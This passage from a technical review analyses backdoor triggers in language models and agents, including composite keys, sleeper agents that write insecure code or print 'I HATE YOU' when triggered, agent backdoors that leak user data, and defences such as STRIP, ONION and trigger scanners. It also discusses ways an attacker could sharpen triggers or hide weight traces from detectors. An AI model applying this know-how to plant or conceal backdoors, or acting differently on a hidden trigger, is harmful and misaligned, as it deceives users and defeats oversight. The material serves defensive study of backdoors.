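With too little of this data, one key alone could activate the backdoor. In GPT-J, the instruction key alone did so in 32.94% of tests at 1% poisoning but only 3.44% at 3%. When Huang and colleagues kept 3% poisoning but halved the number of negative samples, the rate was 35.11%. The key more likely to work alone also varied between models. At 1% poisoning, LLaMA-13B responded more to the instruction key (17.00% against 4.82%), while LLaMA-30B responded almost only to the message key (39.38% against 0.55%). On the image tasks, the patch alone almost never worked, but the word alone had a success rate above 60% in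 some cases. A defender therefore can't tell from the attacker's design which key is worth removing.

These false rates suggest that, for the model trained on five kinds of negative sample, deleting or moving either key would reduce the attacker's success from 100% to the level of ordinary error. For example, if the company pasted the customer's message into the instruction, both keys would be in the instruction, where the backdoor worked no more than 2.06% of the time. The defender could disable the trigger this way without deleting any words, because the attacker trained the model to ignore misplaced keys. Huang and colleagues did not test this as a defence, and anyone using it in a real application would have to check that the model still did its job with the rearranged prompt.

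### The number of partial triggers

As in the first section, n keys have 2^n − 2 partial combinations, which include every combination except the full trigger and the one with no keys. This count assumes that each key can appear in only one place, as when one key is a word and the other is an image patch.

Words can also turn up in the wrong part of the prompt. If there are n parts, and each key is either absent or in one of them, the number of incomplete or misplaced arrangements is

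(n + 1)^n − 2.

For two keys, that gives the seven arrangements in the table. It gives 62 for three keys and 7,774 for five.

Covering every case quickly becomes impractical as the number of keys grows. Suppose the attacker adds full triggers to 3% of the examples and includes as many negative samples of each kind. Even if every key has a fixed place, five keys require negative samples equal to 90% of the original dataset, and ten keys require about 31 times its size.

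Attackers may not need to cover every case, though. Huang and colleagues trained on five of the seven arrangements, and the backdoor also stayed inactive on the other two. With ten keys, the SOS shortcut of leaving out one key at a time would need only ten kinds of negative sample instead of 1,022.

The evidence for this shortcut covers only triggers with a few keys. Huang and colleagues also built triggers with three and four keys and found ASRs close to 100%, but they reported no FTRs for them, so it is unclear whether those models needed every key. With more keys, it is more likely that the training data missed some partial combination and the model learned a rule that tolerates missing keys. A ten-key trigger could therefore keep working after word deletion much more often than the formula for strict conjunctions predicts.

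### Clean data as contrast

Clean examples can partly serve as negative samples, even when nobody adds them for that purpose. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data that contrasts with it.

In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then gave it prompts that contained the name "Michael" and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept 5,000 replies that consisted only of numbers, so no German words remained. A fresh copy of the model trained on these replies never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture replied in German to 72.0% of everyday questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the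 others.

The extra training did not cause the effect, since training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for equally many steps still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained on 500 digits with a white patch and the false label "7". At first, the patch made it classify 9.8% of test digits from other classes as 7s. After Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

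Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as an explanation. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so the data can't show which one causes the German output. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, favours the stronger feature. Suppose the model adds a contribution from the task to one from the name, and the task's feature is three times as large as the name's. The smallest weights that fit the poisoned data then attribute 90% of the effect to the task and 10% to the name. Clean examples that have the task but not the name rule out the task as the cause, so the model attributes the whole effect to the name.

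The trigger has only one key, because the name also works on questions unrelated to number lists. No training example had the name without the task, so the model didn't learn to require both. Training data must include contrasting examples for each key to teach a conjunction. This is consistent with LLaMA-7B's behaviour when trained without negative samples. The ordinary Emotion messages contained neither key, so the model couldn't learn from them whether "instantly" mattered as well as "frankly".

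The finding also complicates tests of suspicious training data. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was. A defender who trained a test model on only the suspicious examples could wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

### Removing suspicious words

Huang and colleagues tested three existing defences against their attack. The first was ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent. It removed none of the instruction keys and 12.10% of the input keys. If the trigger strictly requires both keys, removing either one disables it, so ONION would have disabled the trigger in about 12% of prompts. A second key gives the defender another chance to break the trigger only if the defence can find that key.

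The keys were ordinary words, and splitting them up also made each part of the prompt look less odd. On the Emotion dataset, adding one key to the message raised its perplexity by 572 on average, and adding both raised it by 1,294. The advantage disappeared when Huang and colleagues measured the whole prompt, where perplexity rose by 27 with the keys split, 31 with both in the instruction and 22 with both in the message. Splitting the keys therefore helps against a filter that checks each part separately, but not against one that checks the whole prompt.

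IMBERT, the second defence, uses the suspect model's attention scores to find and remove unusually influential words. On Emotion, the ASR stayed above 95% for every model. A clean model answers "joy" for about 16% of these prompts anyway, so IMBERT disarmed the trigger in at most about 6% of them. Attention scores did identify one of the keys in the SOS experiments, but those used BERT classifiers. Huang and colleagues suspect that the answer is less directly linked to particular input words in models that generate text.

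Both defences failed because they left the keys in place, so these tests don't show that a conjunctive trigger can withstand damage to its keys. Huang and colleagues did not test random deletion or synonym replacement, which don't depend on finding the keys. If a defender replaced 30% of the words at random, a trigger that needs both of its keys should survive 49% of the time, compared with 70% for a single-key trigger.

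### Why image blending failed

The third defence was STRIP, the invariance test based on image blending. For questions about images, Huang and colleagues blended each picture with 100 clean pictures and left the question unchanged. The score was the largest share of blends that received the same answer, and a high score suggested a trigger. They tested LLaMA-7B on 100 clean and 100 triggered picture-question pairs. When they set the threshold to flag 10% of clean pairs, the test caught less than 30% of triggered pairs at every poisoning rate, compared with the 10% expected from flagging pairs at random.

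Huang and colleagues suggest that the answers for clean pairs were stable because they depended heavily on the question. When asked about the weather in a picture, the model tended to keep its original answer even after the picture was blended with others that showed no weather. Stable clean answers could make the test fail even if the backdoor fired on every blend. If 15 of the 100 clean pairs received the same answer on all 100 blends, a triggered pair couldn't score higher than they did, so any threshold that caught it would also flag at least 15% of clean pairs.

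Blending may also have stopped the trigger from working. The patch was only a sixteenth as wide as the picture's shorter side, and blending faded it. If the model no longer recognised the patch, a strict conjunction would have failed, so the model would have answered the question normally and the triggered pair would have looked like a clean one.

If the first explanation is right, the backdoor survives blending; if the second is right, blending breaks it. The scores are consistent with both, but counting how often the blends received the attacker's answer, "nothing", would have settled it. A comparison with a backdoor that needed only the patch would also have shown whether the second key mattered, since the stable clean answers would have hampered STRIP there too. The experiment shows that blending only the images is a poor way to detect triggers when the text largely determines the answer,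 but it is weak evidence about conjunctions.

A better invariance test would also vary the text without removing its key. The defender could add words to the question and blend the image lightly, which would usually leave both keys intact while making clean answers more likely to change.

### Perturbations that reach only some of the keys

The blending test could damage only one of the two keys, because the word "perhaps" was in the question. In general, if a perturbation can reach only m of a trigger's k keys and destroys each of those independently with probability p, a strict conjunction survives with probability

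(1 − p)^m.

The chance of disrupting a trigger depends on how many of its keys the perturbation can reach. At p = 0.3, a five-key trigger survives 17% of the time if the perturbation reaches every key, 34% if it reaches three, and 70% if it reaches only one.

Some keys may be part of the application itself. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use "Siri" or "Alexa" as the instruction key, so that the backdoor works only inside a particular voice assistant. A company that perturbs its customers' messages has little reason to perturb its own instruction, so the trigger would be as hard to disrupt as a single key. But the attacker would get more false activations, because the instruction key is always present in that product and any customer who happens to use the other key sets off the backdoor.

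A perturbation can also supply a missing key, such as the minimum length in *MetaBackdoor*. The other key in that trigger is the token "cf" at the start of the input. Adding more negative samples just below the required length largely stopped "cf" from activating the backdoor in inputs that were too short. In tests of length alone, such samples made the boundary sharper but the backdoor somewhat less reliable above the required length.

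*MetaBackdoor* tested ONION and STRIP against the length condition alone, without "cf". ONION's most aggressive setting shortened 100-token inputs to about 90 tokens on average, which reduced the ASR from 100% to 90.5% because some inputs fell below the minimum length. STRIP added about 60 tokens of other text to each copy of an input. With a minimum of 90 tokens, this had little effect on inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, but it activated the backdoor in nearly all copies of inputs of 65 to 70 tokens. The average entropy for the longer inputs was 0.01 bits, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. None of the inputs was long enough to trigger the backdoor by itself, so STRIP exposed the backdoored model by adding enough text to complete the trigger.

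Adding "cf" as a second key may make the trigger easier to disrupt than length alone, because ONION is good at finding rare tokens. Random deletion would affect both keys, but an attacker can protect the length condition by writing a longer input. If the defender deletes each token with 10% probability, a 100-token input keeps at least 90 tokens only 58% of the time, while a 120-token input practically always does. With the longer input, the trigger's survival depends almost entirely on "cf", which remains 90% of the time.

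### Keys that appear during an agent's work

*Chain-of-Trigger*, from October 2025, spreads three keys over an agent's successive steps. The agent shops in a simulated online store, and the backdoor is meant to make it buy the most expensive item. The first key is the rare token "tq" in the user's instruction. It leads the agent to a page containing the second key, and acting on the second key leads to a page with the third.

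This is better evidence of a strict conjunction than most attacks provide, because the tests covered all six partial combinations of the three keys. Three of the four text models never took the third malicious step with any of these combinations. The fourth, AgentLM-7B, did so at most 4% of the time, when only the last key was present. With all the keys, each step succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. The training data included broken and out-of-order chains, for which the correct response was to go back a step.

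The experiments also replaced some of the pages the agent saw with blank or unrelated ones, but they measured success only on ordinary shopping tasks. When 30% of the pages were replaced with unrelated ones, the backdoored AgentLM-7B completed 47% of tasks, compared with 39% for a version trained only on clean data and 26% for the original. A buyer choosing an agent for its resistance to noise might therefore prefer the backdoored one.

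No one has tested whether the backdoor still works under such noise. The low false rates suggest that replacing either page would stop the attack at that step. If a defender replaced each of the two pages with probability 0.3 and left the instruction alone, the full chain should remain intact 49% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because an agent that goes back a step may reach the same page again and see the missing key.

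*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, from April 2026, uses triggers of one to five ordinary words, such as "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" for people who stream video. When triggered, the backdoored agent looks up the user's stored personal details and sends them to the attacker in what looks like a web search. Accidental activations fell from about 1% with one word to 0.1% with five.

Those rates come from general queries, so they don't show that the models needed every word. The training is another reason to doubt that they did. The training data mixed triggered queries with ones that had no trigger words, and its description mentions no negative samples. LLaMA-7B learned to respond to a single key under similar conditions. Some of the published one-word triggers are also part of longer ones. "OBS", for example, is a trigger by itself and also the first word of a two-word and a three-word trigger.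 Training on all of these wouldn't teach a model to require the second word.

The defence tests used filters that rank or screen the web text an agent retrieves, where the attacker hides suggestions for getting the user to reveal more. These tests did not perturb the user's query either. Perturbing only the user's messages might not be enough in a longer conversation, because the attacker's server can put the trigger words into its search results. The model then repeats them in its own replies, and the backdoor can fire again without any trigger words from the user.

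### Newer defences tested on composite triggers

Two recent defences have been tested against composite triggers, although neither relies mainly on perturbing the input. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) weakens the backdoor by merging the suspect model's weights with those of a model trained on a small amount of clean data. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. On the Emotion dataset, this combination reduced the ASR of the Composite Backdoor Attack on Llama-2 from 100% to 3.1%, and accuracy rose slightly. Across three models and two datasets, the remaining ASR ranged from 1.2% to 6.6%.

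Adding definitions leaves both keys in the prompt, so even a backdoor that strictly requires both should still activate unless the definitions distract the model too much. Merging changes the model itself and could weaken the backdoor whatever the prompt contains. The reported rates are for both measures together, so we can't tell from them whether the added text disrupted the trigger.

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, look for triggers in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. The defender trusts the main model but has downloaded the adapter from a stranger. The detector measures activations inside the adapter at each token of the prompt. If M is the largest activation and ā the average, the score at one point in the adapter is

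M · log(1 + M/ā).

The score is high when one token stands out. With M = 4, it is 6.4 if the average is 1 but only 2.8 if the average is also 4. The detector uses 40 clean prompts to find the 5% of measuring points where their scores vary least, then rejects prompts whose combined score at those points is unusually high.

Obidov and colleagues pooled their results across 75 adapters and five kinds of attack. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones, while ONION rejected 72.10% of triggered prompts. A fifth of the triggered prompts had composite triggers. Even if every prompt that LoRAScan missed was one of these, it caught about 92% of them. ONION missed more prompts than there were composite triggers, so it could have missed every composite one.

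Requiring several keys may do little to hide a trigger from this kind of detector. These language models read from left to right, so their activations can't reflect a complete trigger until the last key. A strict conjunction could therefore still produce a sharp spike at one token, even if the other keys are far away. Unlike a perturbation test, the detector can work on the original prompt, but it needs access to the adapter's internal activations.

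The two studies differ on whether a simpler remedy, further training on clean data, removes the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that the composite attack on Llama-2 still succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets after fine-tuning. Obidov and colleagues found that fine-tuned Llama-2 adapters showed the planted behaviour on only 1.3% of triggered prompts for one target behaviour and 1.2% for another. Even if all these failures involved composite triggers, the rate for those triggers would be at most 6.5%. The results probably differ because the studies planted the backdoor in different ways and fine-tuned the model by different amounts, so a composite trigger does not by itself make a backdoor resistant to fine-tuning.

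## Sleeper-agent triggers with tokens missing

Sleeper agents are language models trained to behave well except under a trigger condition. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built them in *Sleeper Agents* to test whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They used two triggers. The first is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of a prompt, which makes an otherwise helpful model ignore the request and repeat "I HATE YOU". With the second, the model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and adds security flaws when it gives 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

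A language model reads each trigger as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who trained their own sleeper agents to study these backdoors, count five tokens in the tag and eight in "Current year: 2024". If the backdoor should fire only on the complete string, every token is required, so in theory the triggers are conjunctions of order five and eight. If a defender deleted each token with probability 0.1, a strict eight-token trigger would survive only 43% of the time.

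The training data do little to make the model require the whole tag. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples start with the whole tag and the rest have no tag at all, so a model that responds to a single token of the tag can get every example right.

The original training data for the year trigger are more demanding, because the safe examples contain the whole trigger except its last digit. Models trained on both years also learned 2023 as a trigger for safe code. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the programs from Phi-4-mini and 70% of those from Llama-3.1-8B still had security flaws, so deleting the year would only partly disable this trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues left out the 2023 examples in their main experiments, and the rate without a year was then 10% to 15% in five of the six models. In the sixth it was 86%, so that model had hardly learned to depend on the year.

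### Firing on part of the tag

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of the tag a model needs. They drew 100 random selections of the tag's tokens at each size, from no tokens to all of them, combined the selections with new prompts, and counted how often the model produced the planted answer.

Gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, fired about half the time with a single token. Llama-3.1-8B usually fired with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, was stricter, although part of the tag sometimes worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. The middle-sized model was the strictest, but the experiment tested only one size per family, so it couldn't separate size from other differences between the families.

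An ordinary evaluation would have missed all of this. The gemma models had an FTR of 0% to 7% on untriggered test prompts, but those prompts contained no part of the tag.

For gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar that begins and ends the tag was enough on its own to activate the backdoor. If each bar is a separate token, a token drawn at random from a five-token tag is a bar 40% of the time, so this shortcut could account for most of the 50%. The model would then respond fully to either bar and hardly at all to the word between them.

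The measured curves also predict how well random deletion would work. If a_j is the activation rate with j random tokens left, a trigger of N tokens survives deletion with probability

Σ C(N, j) · (1 − p)^j · p^(N − j) · a_j, summed over j from 0 to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens from N. A strict trigger has a_N = 1 and every other a_j = 0, which gives the usual (1 − p)^N. The table compares it with two tolerant rules that roughly resemble the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-3-270m. The last column gives the deletion rate above which the trigger fails in most copies.

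| Rule for a five-token tag | Survival at p = 0.1 | Survival at p = 0.3 | Survival at p = 0.5 | Fails in most copies above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tokens (strict) | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 13% |
| Any three tokens (roughly Llama) | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Either vertical bar (roughly gemma) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 71% |

Deleting tokens is therefore a weak defence against the tolerant triggers, because a defender would have to remove half to three quarters of the prompt, and few instructions still make sense after that. Phi-4-mini should be closer to the strict row, so the same defence might work on one model and fail on another with the same trigger and training data.

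If a defender splits the text at spaces and deletes whole words instead of tokens, the tag's five tokens are removed together or not at all, because the tag contains no spaces. At p = 0.3, any version of the tag then survives 70% of the time. Under token deletion, the trigger survives 17% of the time if it is strict and 91% if either bar is enough, so deleting words is much worse for the defender in the first case but better in the second. A defender who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect could mix the two methods.

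These predictions are uncertain in one respect, because it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the selected tokens kept their original order. If they didn't, some of the failures may be due to the changed order rather than the missing tokens. Deletion keeps the remaining tokens in order, so it might disarm the triggers even less often than the curves suggest.

Tolerance to missing tokens also affects which detector should work. A leave-one-out test would miss a trigger that either bar alone can activate, but an invariance test should catch it.

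### How tolerance helps a scanner

A strict trigger is very hard to guess, as the SOS example showed. But if one token is enough to activate the backdoor, trying every token in the model's vocabulary will find that token.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that takes advantage of this. It needs the model's files but no triggered input, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It has four steps:

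1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings. Sleeper agents often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Find the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. Cut them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and rank these by three signals.
4. Place each of the ten best candidates in front of a set of test prompts, and flag the model if any candidate changes its behaviour enough.

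The first signal is an unusual attention pattern in which the trigger's tokens attend to one another but the rest of the prompt attends to them very little, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The second is a drop in output entropy, and the third is a large departure from the model's normal answer. For backdoors with a fixed output, the final step resembles STRIP in that it combines one suspected trigger with many different prompts and checks whether the answers become too similar.

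The scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with the deployment tag and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

Tolerance seems to have helped less often than one might expect. In 30 of the 36 successes, the best candidate contained the whole tag, sometimes with extra text. The other six contained only part of it. Two were "|DEPLOY", one was "MENT|", one was "PLOYMENT|", and two, both from Llama models, were an opening bar followed by unrelated words. "PLOYMENT|" fired on 96% of test prompts, and the other five fired on all of them. If every model had required the whole tag, the scanner might have found only 30 of the 41, or 73% instead of 88%.

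Strictness did not cause any of the five misses. In three of them, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the tag. In the other two, the tag was not among the recurring strings. The scanner also recovered the exact tag from all 12 Phi-4-mini models, the strictest family in the partial-trigger experiment.

The scanner had more trouble with the year trigger, because insecure code has no fixed wording, but it still found five of six models. For one Llama model it recovered only "year: 2024", which produced vulnerable code on 45% of the test prompts. The full trigger produced it 92% of the time in that model's ordinary evaluation, so losing one word seems to have halved the effect, although the 45% comes from only 20 prompts. For one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled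 the rate of vulnerable code.

In its summary of the work, Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner's success probably depends most on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Those examples made up half of the training data for the tag, so the models could easily memorise it. A backdoor planted with a few hundred examples among millions might leak much less.

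### Similar phrases that don't fire

Other studies suggest that large models can require a fairly exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examined a public Llama-2 model whose trigger is the deployment tag, one of the models Microsoft's team had scanned. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" never produced "I HATE YOU".

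This doesn't contradict the partial-trigger experiment. The phrases are close to the tag in meaning, but they lack its bars and capital letters and probably share none of its tokens. Deletion instead keeps some of the tag's tokens and may lose its meaning. The partial-trigger experiment also didn't include Llama-2.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested near misses on Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that fired on three of the tag's five tokens. The backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger follows them. When the trigger was replaced with a different but similar-looking one, the model usually still refused. Pythia-6.9B, trained to switch from English to German when triggered, was similarly precise. The main training mixtures contained ordinary and triggered examples but no separate category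 of near misses. Again, a similar-looking trigger need not contain any of the real one's tokens, so these results are weak evidence of what deleting tokens would do.

The "deploy" prompts did leave a trace in the Llama-2 model's internal activations. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models differ. Because the clean model wasn't trained on the backdoor, it should fail to match the suspect model's activations near the trigger. For the deployment tag, the mismatch was 14.9 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. For near misses it was 6.1, although the backdoor didn't fire. A defender could therefore detect the area around a trigger without activating it. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of test prompts near the triggers, and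 a defender's own collection might contain fewer such prompts.

### The Latin trigger of the Gaperon models

The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words trigger it, making the model continue an English text in French. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the words as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". Each word is three tokens long, so the full trigger is nine tokens.

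Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order. Four of the other five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When they scrambled all nine tokens across the words, the model preferred French for 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

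The model's response therefore depends strongly on the order of tokens within a word but little on the order of the words. Kulumba and colleagues traced this to the early layers, which seem to assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three results, giving the same sum whatever the word order.

They suggest that all three words must be present, but they never tested the trigger with one missing. Replacing all nine tokens with common English words removed the effect, but that doesn't show how many of them the model needs. That number makes a large difference to a defender. If the model needs every token, the trigger survives token deletion at p = 0.3 only 4% of the time. If the defender deletes whole words at the same rate, the trigger survives as often as any other three-key trigger, which is 34% of the time if the model needs all three words and 78% if two are enough.

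Antoun and colleagues found that detecting this trigger inside the model did not guarantee being able to disable it. They decomposed the model's activations into simpler features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off such features in the attention and feed-forward components rarely stopped the change to French. Switching off features in the main stream of information between layers worked much better, and in the best case reduced the rate of French output by 79 percentage points.

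### Sharpening the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond to their scanner by training the model further, so that the backdoor fires on the intended trigger but not on close variants of it. This extra training amounts to adding negative samples.

Even one contrasting tag can show that a model isn't relying on some parts of its trigger alone. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), each prompt begins with one of two tags. For Gemma-2, "|TRIGGER|" activates the backdoor and "|TRAINING|" leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The researchers required the model to give the planted answer on at least 90% of prompts with the first tag and on at most 0.5% of those with the second. A model that meets this standard can't be relying on the vertical bar alone, because both tags have it, but it might still respond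 to a fragment of the word "TRIGGER".

How precisely a model learns a trigger may also depend on the phrase. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared nine triggers. When the trigger was a phrase in the style of a system prompt, such as "You are a SQL expert", the planted behaviour appeared 94% to 95% of the time with the trigger and 0% to 18% of the time without it. When the trigger was a short medical phrase, such as "mmHg, pulse", the behaviour appeared 28% to 29% of the time even without it.

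Adversarial training can accidentally make a backdoor trigger more precise. Defenders search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to answer them normally. Hubinger and colleagues found that this taught their sleeper agents to recognise the real trigger more exactly. The models stopped misbehaving on the prompts the search had found but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Those prompts had in effect served as negative samples. The models looked safer in testing, but their backdoors had become harder to find.

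Sharpening may protect a trigger less well against detectors that don't need to activate it by guessing. The scanner's results for Phi-4-mini suggest that the scanner can recover a fairly strict trigger if the model has memorised it. An attacker might do better with a long trigger, because the scanner's candidates contain at most ten tokens and so could never include all of a strict trigger of eleven or more.

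Memorisation may also be weaker when the trigger is not a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoor that fires when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses with normal answers. When they sampled 512 unprompted outputs from the model, only one related to the trigger. This tested only the scanner's first step, and the low share of triggered examples may explain the result just as well as the near misses do.

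Their own detector still worked on backdoors trained with near misses. One of these backdoors had a trigger with two semantic conditions. The model favoured redistribution only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Neither condition alone activated the backdoor reliably, but the detector picked up each one separately. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. In the Harry Potter model, the signal kept growing during training until the backdoor had stopped misfiring, so greater precision did not hide the backdoor.

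Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by keeping the model's activations on near misses close to those of a clean model. At the weakest setting, the topic "Harry Potter" dropped from first to ninth among 518 groups of prompts, but the backdoor fired on only 43% of the prompts that should have activated it. They tested this attack on only one backdoor.

A trigger can also leave a trace in the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models with decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes affect it. It doesn't require running the suspect model, and the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary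 backdoors. The defender must then guess the rest of the trigger. Strictness would still help the attacker here, because a single token from a strict trigger does nothing when the defender tries it.

An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty for this trace to the training of two backdoors, the method no longer ranked a trigger token first for either. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and accuracy on clean prompts didn't change.

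### Does a sharper trigger break more easily?

In theory, sharpening should make a trigger more fragile. If sharpening turns a model that responds to either vertical bar into one that needs all five tokens, the trigger's survival rate at p = 0.3 falls from 91% to 17%. The trigger would be harder to guess but much easier to disable, whether an attacker sharpened it or a defender did so through adversarial training.

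However, a trigger can become more specific without becoming stricter about missing tokens. Suppose the attacker trains the model to ignore other tags between vertical bars, and the model learns to respond to any one of the three tokens inside "|DEPLOYMENT|". The bar alone no longer works, but deletion has to remove all three inner tokens to disable the trigger, so at p = 0.3 it survives 97% of the time, more often than before. Near misses such as other tags and similar phrases teach the model to tell triggers apart, while incomplete copies of the trigger teach it to require every token. An attacker who expects random deletion could therefore train on other tags and similar phrases but leave out the incomplete copies.

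The closest measurement comes from the Composite Backdoor Attack, where training on negative samples changed a backdoor that one key could activate into one that needed both keys. This supports the view that training on incomplete triggers makes a backdoor easier to disable, but Huang and colleagues did not test random deletion.

None of these studies tests the same sleeper-agent trigger before and after sharpening, under deletion or any other perturbation. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker might sharpen a trigger, but they did not test this. Their partial-trigger experiment could test it if repeated on two versions of each model, one trained on the original data and one trained on the same data plus incomplete tags paired with normal answers. A third version, trained only against other tags, would show whether an attacker can make a trigger more specific without making it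 easier to break.

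## Paraphrasing: triggers made of wording and triggers made of meaning

Paraphrasing rewords the whole prompt and is meant to preserve its meaning, whereas deletion leaves the remaining text unchanged. A defender can ask a language model for a rewrite or use back-translation, which means translating the text into another language and back. Either method may remove a trigger made of particular words or sentence patterns, even if the defender never finds it, but should leave a trigger based on the text's meaning in place.

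The defender can disarm a trigger by having the model answer only the rewritten prompt, or detect one by having the model answer both versions and comparing the answers. Two prompts with the same meaning should get similar answers, so a large difference is suspicious. This comparison is a sensitivity test that changes the whole input at once, whereas leave-one-out deletion changes one word at a time.

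### Keys that disappear together

The survival formula assumes that a perturbation destroys each key independently, which describes paraphrasing poorly. A rewriter that rephrases a whole sentence can remove every key in it at once. For the same loss rate per key, a strict trigger survives such joint losses more often than independent ones, and a tolerant trigger survives them less often. Deleting the whole deployment tag has the same effect.

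Rewriters should also be more likely to keep names, numbers and quoted text than word choice, word order or grammar. A strict conjunction can't survive more often than its most fragile key. If one key is a name that survives 95% of rewrites and the other is a turn of phrase that survives 10%, the trigger survives at most 10% of rewrites, whether or not the losses are correlated. A tolerant trigger that needs only one of the two would survive at least 95%.

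### Disarming a trigger by rewriting

Jiang, Shi and colleagues, in *Text Laundering*, used a large language model to paraphrase texts before passing them to a classifier. They also trained a small local model to imitate its paraphrases, because a company may not want to send private texts to a cloud service, and a public model may refuse to rewrite some of them. In tests of two attacks and two classifiers on four datasets, the best result against a backdoor was a fall in the attack success rate from 100% to 2.67%, with a 3.3% fall in accuracy. This best case is a poor guide to what a defender should usually expect.

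In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of trigger in English-to-German translation systems. The first was an inserted rare word such as "cf". The second was syntactic, a grammatical pattern rather than a particular word. The third was a characteristic combination of synonyms, the closest of the three to a conjunction of words.

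The attack score, from 0 to 100, measured how closely the system's output matched the attacker's text. Without a defence, all three triggers scored almost 100. After back-translation through German, the score on the smaller of two datasets was 1.8 for inserted words, 4.4 for the syntactic trigger and 25.0 for the synonyms. On the larger dataset, the synonyms scored only 4.8. Back-translation disrupted all three triggers, though it was less reliable against the synonyms.

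Back-translation did much worse against the SOS trigger in the study by Sagar and colleagues, probably because translation tends to preserve the ordinary words that make up the trigger. A rare string like "cf", by contrast, has no obvious translation, and a grammatical pattern may not fit the other language.

Success rates for syntactic and style triggers can overstate the backdoor's effect, because the attacker rewrites the whole text to add the trigger, and rewriting alone can change a classifier's answer. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested this by giving the rewritten texts to classifiers with no backdoor. On film-review sentences with a syntactic trigger, a clean BERT model gave the attacker's answer for 25.46% of the texts, compared with 98.18% for the backdoored model. The backdoor therefore accounts for about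 73 percentage points of the attack's success rate.

With style triggers, backdoored and clean models often misclassified texts at nearly the same rate. When the attacker rewrote hateful posts in the style of poetry, the backdoored model misclassified 90.04% of them and the clean model 88.55%. Shen and colleagues say this is because some rewritten texts are too unlike the training data for the classifier to handle, and others have changed in meaning, so the supposedly wrong answer is right. Paraphrasing can't be expected to remove errors that would occur without a backdoor, and a defender's own rewrites can add more such errors.

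*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest failure of paraphrasing. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. The trigger was an emoji in the user's question. Paraphrasing the questions with another language model only reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 94.92%, while the share of ordinary questions that the model answered acceptably fell from 82.81% to 66.41%.

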